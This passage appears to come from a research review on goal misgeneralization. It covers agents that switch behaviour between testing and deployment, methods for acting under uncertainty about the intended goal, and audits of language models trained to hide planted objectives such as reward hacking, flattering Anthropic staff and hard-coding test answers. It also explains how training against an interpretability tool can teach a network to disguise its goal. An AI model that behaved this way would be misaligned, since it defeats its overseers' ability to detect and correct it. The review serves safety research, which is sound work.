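These figures come from 100,000 simulated runs for each agent in each setting. Santos-Grueiro wrote the two agents' rules by hand, so the simulation shows how completely a test can miss a difference between agents, but not whether training would produce one.

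How closely behavior in testing must match behavior in deployment depends on how well the agent can tell them apart. Let $I$ be the mutual information, in natural units, between what the agent observes and whether it is in testing or deployment, with both equally likely beforehand. Let $V$ be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. Santos-Grueiro derives the bound

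$$V\le\sqrt{2I}.$$

If the agent's observations let it guess the setting correctly 55% of the time, $I$ is about 0.005 and $V$ can be at most 0.10. If it can guess correctly 90% of the time, $I$ is about 0.37 and the bound rises to 0.86. Making tests resemble real use therefore limits how far behavior can change on average, but it doesn't rule out rare disasters. A situation that arises once in 1,000 deployment runs and never in testing adds only about 0.0003 to $I$, yet the agent could act badly every time it arises.

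Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial evaluations from real use, though they do not test this themselves. Santos-Grueiro's experiment adds little to that evidence. A small Llama model learned to output one label when an opening message announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. With the original messages, it was right every time on new prompts. With reworded messages, it was right in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and produced neither label in about two thirds of them. When the reworded message announced deployment, it gave the evaluation label 501 times and the deployment label once. The model seems to have learned particular phrases rather than the idea of being under evaluation.

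Santos-Grueiro also argues that a bias toward simplicity does not rule out conditional policies, because this training needed only about 1,500 examples. But the training rewarded the switch directly, with examples of both kinds. It shows that a network can learn to switch, but not whether training would produce a switch that it never rewarded.

The date is an especially hard cue to remove. Barzdukas and colleagues labeled questions with the years 2024 to 2027 and built a model from three policies, which answer questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refuse later ones. At first, the model mostly followed the 2024 policy. Training on 2025 questions raised the 2025 policy's share to 81%, and further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 policy's share to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

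None of the three policies answered questions from 2027, so choosing among them could not have produced a correct answer for that year. Training did not teach the model to ignore the labels altogether, though it could have. Barzdukas and colleagues use this result to question a proposal to keep updating models on recent tasks from deployment. Such updates shorten the gap between training and use, from years to perhaps days. This may be enough when mistakes are minor and reversible, but it is little reassurance when a single mistake would be catastrophic.

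A set of shifts fixed before deployment cannot, even in principle, include data from the future. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest keeping signs of the date out of prompts as far as possible. Designers could also write "2027" on training questions before 2027 arrives, which would make that label useless as a cue. But they could not include the events of that year, and a model that reads about those events in deployment could work out the date without any label.

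## Can an agent be trained to act well while its intended goal remains uncertain?

Designers who cannot rule out every wrong goal before deployment could build an agent that considers several goals compatible with its training. The agent would act in ways acceptable under all of them, or ask the designers which one they meant. Adversarial training requires levels that distinguish the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to asking an expert for help as an alternative when designers lack such levels before deployment.

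### Choosing between two goals

Suppose the coin lies halfway along a CoinRun level, far from the quickest route to the end. The agent's training fits both "touch the coin" and "reach the end". It can go to the coin, go to the end, or ask its designers, which takes some of their time.

| Action | Score if the goal is the coin | Score if the goal is the end | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
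| Go to the end | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An agent that chooses the best worst case will ask. With $\mathcal{G}$ as the set of candidate goals, it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{R\in\mathcal{G}}\;V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

This has the same form as distributionally robust optimization, but the ambiguity set contains goals instead of distributions over environments. The set must still contain the right one, which here is the intended goal. If the designers want the agent to get the coin but $\mathcal{G}$ contains only "reach the end", the agent goes to the end without asking and scores 0.

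Adding more goals is not always safer. Suppose $\mathcal{G}$ also includes a goal under which asking scores 0 and the other two actions score 0.5. Every action in the table then has a worst case of 0, so the rule no longer favors asking. An agent that assigns probabilities to the goals can give such a far-fetched goal very little weight. With only the original two goals, it would ask if it assigned "coin" a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and otherwise pursue the more likely goal.

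Adding a constant to all of one goal's scores doesn't change the best action under that goal, but it can change the worst-case choice. If we subtract 1 from every score in the "end" column, the worst cases become $-1$ for the coin, 0 for the end and $-0.3$ for asking, so the agent goes to the end instead of asking. Using regret avoids this problem, because regret compares each action with the best one under the same goal. Asking then has a regret of 0.3 under both goals, whatever constant we add. Multiplying one goal's scores by 10 could still change the choice, so designers also need to put the goals on a common scale.

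### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to a reward that a designer has written down. An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers it to drive on dirt rather than grass. Her reward works well on the maps she has in mind, but she never considers that the robot might meet lava. A robot that took her reward literally would drive through the lava. The paper's method treats the reward as evidence of what Alice wants, assuming that she probably chose one that leads to good behavior on her training map.

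Let $w^*$ be the weights that Alice's true reward gives to each type of terrain, $\tilde w$ the weights she wrote down and $\tilde M$ the training map. The list $\phi(\xi)$ describes how much of each terrain a route $\xi$ crosses. The model says that

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^*\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\,]\big),$$

where the average covers the routes that the robot would take on the training map under $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ sets how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate $w^*$.

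Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards, one that leads the robot along dirt and one that leads it over grass, and that $\beta$ is 1. If she prefers dirt, so that the dirt route is worth 2 to her and the grass route 0, she writes the first reward with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. If she prefers grass by the same amount, the probability is about 0.12. Seeing the first reward therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers dirt rather than grass by about seven.

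Two candidates both prefer dirt, but one is indifferent to lava and the other gives $-10$ for each square of it. No route on the training map crosses lava, so Alice would write the same reward with probability 0.88 in both cases. Her choice gives the robot no evidence about lava, so both candidates keep their initial probabilities.

The robot also has to use this uncertainty when it plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing the average reward over the candidates is the same as planning with a single mean reward, which ignores the uncertainty. Their robot instead samples candidate rewards and picks the route whose lowest total reward under any of them is highest. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of an agent that is still unsure about one square after learning from demonstrations. The agent cuts through the square when it plans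 with the mean reward, because the shortcut is worth 8.0 and going around is worth 5.2. When it subtracts two standard deviations to allow for its uncertainty, the shortcut is worth only 2.7 and the agent goes around.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on simulated maps that had no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. In the simplest version, the robot could identify each terrain type directly, and it avoided the lava. In a harder version, it had no lava indicator and received 50 numbers describing each square. It still mostly avoided lava if Alice's reward used those numbers directly, but it did worse when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

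In another version, which is closer to CoinRun, two sensors always agreed about the terrain in training, just as the coin was always at the end of the level. In the test, some squares registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. Alice's reward relied on one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have worked equally well in training, so the robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

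The method has two main limitations. First, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest addressing this by asking the designer follow-up questions. Second, the candidate rewards must include the true reward or something close to it. Their candidates were all weighted sums of given features, and if the robot received terrain types as color values, there might be no such sum that matched what Alice wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also has to start from a prior over possible true rewards.

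### Worst cases over larger sets of rewards

More recent work measures how much loss the remaining uncertainty could cause. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start with the set of all rewards that fit the available feedback and choose whatever minimizes the loss under the worst reward in that set. The actual loss can't exceed this worst-case loss as long as the true reward is in the set. They also use the worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the feedback is for the task. In the CoinRun example, with regret as the loss, it is 0.3 if the agent can ask. If the designers can accept a loss of at most 0.1, no choice is good enough, so they need either more feedback or a weaker guarantee.

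Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define the set by correlation. They start from a reference policy and a written reward, and assume that the true reward has a correlation of $r$ with the written one in the situations the reference policy visits. They put all the candidate rewards on a common scale by fixing their mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. Let $m$ be the new policy's average written reward on this scale, so that the reference policy scores 0, and let $\chi^2$ measure how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from those of the reference policy. The improvement in true reward is then at least

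$$r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}.$$

With $r=0.6$, a policy with $m=1$ and $\chi^2=1.25$ is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy by at least $0.6-0.8\times0.5=0.2$. A policy with $m=2$ and $\chi^2=8$ departs much further from the reference policy. It scores twice as well on the written reward, but its lower bound is $1.2-0.8\times2=-0.4$, so it could do worse than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues train agents to maximize this lower bound.

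In five simulated settings, including traffic control and pandemic policy, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier method that also penalizes departures from the reference policy. One variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. When the true reward depended on features missing from the written one, such as the political cost of pandemic measures, this variant lost some of its advantage, while the version without the assumption lost very little.

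The correlation does not constrain the true reward in situations that the reference policy never visits, so the reward there could be arbitrarily bad. The bound applies only to policies that avoid those situations. When the trained policies did enter them, Liu and colleagues excluded those runs from the worst-case scores and reported separately how often this happened. If the reference policy had never encountered a coin in the middle of a level, the method would give an agent reason to avoid one there, but could not establish whether the designers wanted the agent to collect it.

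### Finding candidates through disagreement

All these methods need someone to supply the candidate goals, or at least to choose the family they come from. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses unlabeled examples from deployment to find candidates. The paper studies classifiers. In its running example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so "classify by animal" and "classify by background" both fit the photographs perfectly.

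Their network has several output parts, called heads, and each learns to classify the training photographs correctly. The method also trains the heads to give statistically independent answers on unlabeled new photographs, some of which show cows on sand or camels on grass. For heads $i$ and $j$ with answers $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$, it reduces

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big),$$

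which is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Lee and colleagues did not simply reward disagreement, because a head could then rely on the same feature as its neighbor and give the opposite answer. Once the heads have diverged, the method finds the photographs on which they disagree most, asks a person to label a few, and keeps the most accurate head.

In one test, Lee and colleagues trained networks on photographs that showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. They then compared approaches by their accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background each classified worst. Their method scored 82.4%, while two networks trained independently and used together scored 34.8%. Using labels to choose between the independent networks raised the score only to 36.0%, because both had learned much the same rule. With four labels from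 the new data, their method outperformed two kinds of fine-tuning that used 128.

This deals with part of the problem of the missing goal, since nobody had to think of "classify by background" beforehand. But the method can search only for distinctions that matter in the unlabeled data, which must already include cows on sand. How often they appear matters too. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) analyzes a simple task in which the first classifier has learned the wrong feature. In that task, a version of Lee and colleagues' method that trains the classifiers in sequence finds the intended rule only if the two features are uncorrelated in the unlabeled data, while another method, D-BAT, requires them to be inversely correlated. Designers who don't know the intended labels may not know which case applies.

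Other researchers have applied similar ideas to rewards. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent that learns from rewarded levels with the coin on the right, then studies unrewarded levels with the coin elsewhere. The agent forms two candidate rewards, "get the coin" and "go to the right", and produces typical images that each would score highly, so that a person can pick the intended one. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) describes a method that asks people to compare pairs of runs that the remaining candidate rewards rank differently. Either answer rules out some candidates, and the paper proves a limit on how many questions the method needs if all the answers are correct.

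However, the answers may be wrong. In Friedl and colleagues' example of the engineer who misses subtle flaws in code, one head might learn to predict whether the code is flawed and another whether the engineer would call it flawed. The method would then query the engineer on the programs where the two heads disagree, which are the ones the engineer misjudges, and would keep the head that predicts the engineer's verdict.

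### Asking during deployment

An agent can also leave some questions until they come up. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that may ask a mentor what to do, in a setting where some mistakes are irreparable. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in a standard model that has no catastrophes, one algorithm can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often as the time horizon grows.

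A small risk at each step matters because the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step. An agent that is safe with probability 0.9999 at each of 10,000 steps has only a 37% chance of staying safe through all of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor, not just its average per step, to approach zero as the number of steps grows.

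These results concern algorithms designed to decide when to ask for help. A network trained in the ordinary way may have settled on one goal, and nothing would then prompt it to ask about the others. This is the most serious objection to relying on uncertainty about goals, and Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested it directly in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one CoinRun agent with the coin always on the far right, and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its next move.

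At first, the agent asked for help when it was unsure of its next move, for instance when even its most probable move had a low probability. Trinh and colleagues tried five such measures of uncertainty, and the agent did better with each of them than with no help. But it rarely asked when it came across the coin partway through a level. It asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. We would expect this if its goal was to go right, because it would have no reason to be unsure until it reached the wall and the level did not end.

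An agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, did significantly better than agents using any of the five measures. Random requests come early as well as late. An agent with a 10% chance of asking at each step has an 88% chance of asking at least once in its first 20 steps, even if it recognizes nothing unusual.

### Can a separate system decide when to ask?

One reply to the objection is to keep the uncertainty outside the network. In Alice's robot, a planner explicitly compares the candidate rewards and chooses the route. The robot's perception network only has to describe the terrain well enough, so it does not matter whether that network has a goal. Training a network against a worst-case reward, as Liu and colleagues do, gives less assurance. The training favors cautious behavior, but the finished network need not represent the set of rewards that made caution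 worthwhile.

Designers can also add a separate detector to an existing agent. Trinh and colleagues used Deep SVDD, a method that learns what ordinary inputs look like and scores new ones by how far they differ. When they ran the detector on the game's images, it barely outperformed the five measures of uncertainty, which they suggest is because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal features, performing about as well as asking at random, but the requests it triggered had no apparent connection to the coin.

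To find out what a better rule could achieve, they trained two controllers on the test levels themselves. Each decided at every step whether the agent or the expert should act, and both did better than the expert alone.

| What the controller received | Requests with the coin on screen | Requests without it |
|---|---|---|
| The game's image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

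The first controller had learned to ask about the coin, while the second tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins in its training lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin, which would explain why none of the methods based on them asked at the right moment. The coin was visible in the image, and a separate system could use that information. But the successful controller had trained on levels with moved coins, and designers who have those levels could instead train the agent to get the coin.

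Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, tried to choose an asking rule without such levels. They trained a weakened copy of the agent on only a few tasks and had the full agent act as its expert. They then picked the rule that worked best for this pair and used it for the full agent and the real expert. In a comparison of 23 methods across 19 environments, methods that used this procedure came first in 14, though no single method came first in more than three. Random asking was again surprisingly strong. Most of the methods fell well short of controllers trained on the test tasks. Those controllers usually did better when they received the raw observations.

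This procedure suits an agent that lacks skill, since the weakened copy fails at tasks the full agent can do. It is less suited to an agent with the wrong goal, because the full agent, which stands in for the expert, has the same goal and would also run past a moved coin. The benchmark's version of CoinRun makes the levels harder and does not test this case.

A detector for unfamiliar inputs does not need a list of goals. If it were trained on dry CoinRun levels, it might flag a flooded one even though nobody had thought of floods. But it cannot distinguish the differences that matter for the goal from those that don't. A new background could trigger it more easily than a coin a few pixels wide, so its designers would have to choose between a low threshold that prompts many needless questions and a high one that might miss the coin.

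## Can evidence from inside the network settle what behavior cannot?

The detectors for unfamiliar inputs used a CoinRun agent's internal features to decide when it needed help. Researchers can also search inside a network for its goal. Suppose two agents make the same moves in every training level, but one agent's moves depend on a group of activations (numbers a network computes while processing an input) that track the coin's position, while the other's depend on activations that track the end wall. Someone who could read these activations could predict that the agents will act differently once the coin moves.

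The proofs about ambiguous training do not rule out using evidence from inside the network to identify an agent's objective, because they concern what can be inferred from its behavior in training. The weights of a finished network determine how it will act in every situation, including those its designers never imagined, but that information is hard to extract. If designers can build a level with a moved coin, running the agent in it is a more direct test than studying its activations. Internal evidence is most valuable for situations they cannot build or have not thought of.

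### What a claim about an internal objective needs

Anyone who claims to have found a network's internal objective should be able to identify a representation and say what it encodes, for example a set of activations that are high wherever the coin is. Finding such a representation is weak evidence on its own, because an agent that avoided coins would also have to represent where they are, and a network can compute things it never uses.

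Researchers therefore also need to change the representation and check that behavior changes to match. If they write a false coin position into the network and the agent goes there, its moves depend on that representation. Even this test can mislead, since an edit may put the network into a state that no real level produces.

The claim should also correctly predict what the agent does in a situation that played no part in the search for the representation. Someone who says that an agent pursues coins should be able to predict, before the test, whether it will choose a coin or a gem. Otherwise the claim may hold only in the levels they studied, which is the same weakness that behavioral objectives have.

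### The agent that went to the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to meet these requirements. It studied how a network with 3.5 million parameters chose where to go in a maze. The network belonged to one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese, which during training always lay in a 5-by-5 region at the top right.

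Mini and colleagues first studied the agent's behavior in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Always guessing "cheese" would therefore have been right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model that used three distances, such as the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the path. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursued several goals depending on the context, which supports the earlier doubt about whether a trained agent has a single goal.

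Mini and colleagues then inspected the 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. They found 11 channels whose high values marked the cheese's position.

One test replaced the channels' activations with activations from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's most probable move at the point of choice in 11% of cases when the positions matched and 40% when they differed. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

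Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by changing just one of 32,768 activations. When they set an activation in one channel to 5.5, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation's position. They could not send it everywhere, and targets far from its usual path to the corner were harder to reach.

They measured how well an edit steered the agent to a target by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step route, that means a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance, respectively, of reaching the target without a wrong move. Moving the cheese itself to the target worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find.

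Another set of edits worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese and took the difference. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They calculated a similar difference for the corner, and adding it drew the agent toward the corner. Subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there, although designers would have wanted that effect because the corner was the unintended goal.

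This is good evidence that the network represents the position of the cheese and uses it to choose moves. It is weaker evidence about what the agent will do in a new maze, because the 82.4% accuracy came from distances in the maze, not activations. Someone who had found only the cheese channels might have concluded that training had succeeded, but a network can contain the intended goal alongside another goal that sometimes overrides it.

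### Audits of models with planted objectives

Language models are much larger, and nobody can inspect their channels one by one. To test whether investigators could still discover a hidden objective, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking and then to conceal this objective (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Four teams looked for it without knowing what it was, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

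The result shows that outsiders can sometimes uncover an objective that a model's answers do not reveal. But Marks and colleagues had planted the objective, so they knew it existed and could check each team's conclusion against it. The designers of an ordinary agent do not know whether it has one unintended goal, several or none, and they have no known answer to check their conclusions against.

Audits with human teams are also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer cannot take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. It examined 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. Half the versions had learned the behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were further trained not to confess. The investigator had ten guesses at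 the behavior, and it examined each version 16 times with each set of tools.

With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools did not look inside the model. One helper program raised the success rate to 58.0% by writing many passages for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that used activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points.

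One planted behavior depended on context, like the reversed goal in flooded levels. Models with this behavior gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Conversation rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that used activations helped. The investigator did much better with a helper that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, finding the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

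Part of the problem was the investigator, and a better one might have learned more from the same evidence. For example, some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. A tool that breaks activations into more readable components found some related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

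The comparison also favors conversation because every planted behavior appears in some conversation that an investigator could have with the model. AuditBench does not test goals that affect behavior only in circumstances nobody could reproduce. For such goals, questioning the model might reveal nothing, and internal evidence could be the only kind available.

### Tools that turn activations into words

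One of the tools in AuditBench was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model that they want to study. They give it a prompt with some placeholder symbols and a question, such as "Is this statement true?", and then add the other model's activations to its own at the placeholders:

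$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's own list of activations and $v$ is the list from the model under study. The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$ before adding it, so activations from different sources have a similar effect. Training uses about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions and exercises in predicting the words around a given activation.

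Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that hide something. In one test, each model gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal evidence. In another, models followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle was not trained on activations from models with such secrets, so these results show some ability to generalize. But it was often wrong, and it usually gave an answer even when its confidence was low.

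An auditor might cope with an oracle's frequent errors if its outputs indicated which answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this with four oracles whose accuracy at naming the secret word ranged from 17% to 65%. When prompted to state their confidence as a number, the oracles gave uninformative answers. One gave 100% confidence for both a correct answer and a wrong one.

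Agreement between repeated answers is a better guide. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026), an oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. Among cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy was 94.3%. But these made up only 19.4% of cases, so the auditor would have no reliable answer for the other four fifths.

Torrielli and colleagues got the best results by giving the oracle a list of 20 words and scoring each one, which more than doubled one oracle's accuracy. This method requires the auditor to know the possible answers in advance. An auditor who listed "touch the coin" and "reach the end" would get one of these as the best match even if the agent's only objective was to finish the episode.

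Even a correct answer may not come from the model's internal state. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text near an activation and bases its answer on that text. The auditor could then have learned as much by reading the text herself. The paper also reports that many answers were too vague to check, and that the oracle made confident errors when it had to be specific.

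Some poor results reflect how researchers score the answers. When asked to recognize flattery, one oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "no" to everything. Bauer and colleagues instead compared the strength of its "yes" and "no" signals. This measure ranked a flattering case above a non-flattering one 83% of the time, so the oracle had detected a difference that its answers did not show.

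A more recent tool learns without answers supplied by people. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. With $h$ as the original activation, $z$ as the description and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ as the rebuilt version, training reduces the average of

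$$\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2.$$

A description therefore has to preserve information about the activation, but this objective does not require the description's claims to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that were right about the general theme of a text but contained made-up details, such as a king from the correct dynasty whom the text never mentioned.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched something that affects behavior. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, the tool's description suggested that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

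Fraser-Taliente et al. then gave the tool to AI agents investigating the model from the audit by Marks et al. These agents found the source of the model's misalignment more effectively than agents without the tool, and they could do so without seeing the data that had caused it. This is progress on earlier automated audits, but the agents were again looking for a planted objective. Karvonen et al. and Sheshadri et al. both warn that the narrow training used to plant an objective may leave simpler traces than the ordinary training of a large model.

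### Many explanations of one network

Even with better tools, several explanations might still fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for all the explanations of a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which give the same answers by different intermediate steps.

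Méloux and colleagues first examined every part of the network that could work on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each part as logical steps consistent with their activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per part.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible procedures and searching for neurons that might carry out each step. They accepted a match only if changing a step in the procedure always had the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. 159 matches passed this test, including some for each procedure. So even an explanation that correctly predicts the effects of editing a network may not be the only one that does.

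When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but not to one.

One response they suggest is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. This works well when the explanations agree about everything that matters. An engineer who wants to know whether an agent will go to the corner does not have to choose between two explanations that both imply it will. All the explanations of the XOR network give the right output for its four combinations of inputs, so for most purposes their differences do not matter, just as potential shaping does not affect an agent's choices.

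The differences between the explanations matter when they predict different behavior in situations researchers cannot build and test, because researchers then have to choose on other grounds. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, because it did not narrow the explanations to one in their experiments, and a single extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject an otherwise good explanation.

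Méloux and colleagues also consider stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states or to pass several kinds of test. These standards could rule out many of the 45,543 interpretations, but the paper does not show that only one would remain. The networks were tiny, and the researchers acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

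### Training against the tool

Designers might want to use internal evidence to shape a goal during training as well as to inspect it afterward. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result does not cover feedback from inside the network. Suppose a tool gives each agent a score $D(\pi)$ for signs of an unwanted goal. Designers could add this score to the ordinary training loss $L(\pi)$, with a weight $\lambda$:

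$$\min_{\pi}\;L(\pi)+\lambda D(\pi).$$

Training can lower $D$ by removing the unwanted goal or by representing it in a form that the tool does not recognize. In the second case, a later part of the network can convert this form back, as in Bing and colleagues' result on scrambled variables, so the agent's behavior need not change. An agent that still wanted to reach the corner could therefore get a perfect score, and its designers would have lost the evidence they had used to detect the goal.

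Discarding the agents a tool flags selects less strongly for agents that evade it than training against the tool does, but the same problem can arise. Suppose the tool flags 90% of agents with the wrong goal and 10% of agents with the right one. If 20 of 100 agents have the wrong goal, discarding the flagged agents leaves 72 with the right goal and 2 with the wrong one, so the share with the wrong goal falls from 20% to under 3%. But suppose the training method's inductive bias gives every agent the wrong goal, as it may have done in CoinRun. Designers who kept training new agents until one passed would need about ten attempts on average, and the agent that passed would still have the wrong goal.

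Training directly on $D$ could find such failures much faster, because it adjusts the network toward whatever lowers the score. The tool's 90% success rate before training would be weak evidence of its accuracy afterward. How often this would happen depends on whether training more easily changes a goal or disguises it, which the argument alone does not settle.

AuditBench does not measure what happens when models are trained against the tools that read their activations. Its closest evidence comes from training against confession, in which Sheshadri and colleagues penalized only what the models said. Even so, when this training was stronger, tools that used activations went from helping the investigator to hindering it on models that had learned from documents. Training against the tools themselves might do more damage.

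Designers can reduce the risk by using one tool in training and keeping a different one for the final check. They can also use internal evidence to find faults in the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in another language. Correcting such examples removes a cause of the behavior without rewarding the network for changing the tool's output. But if designers repeated the process until the tool showed nothing wrong, they would again be favoring networks whose faults the tool misses.
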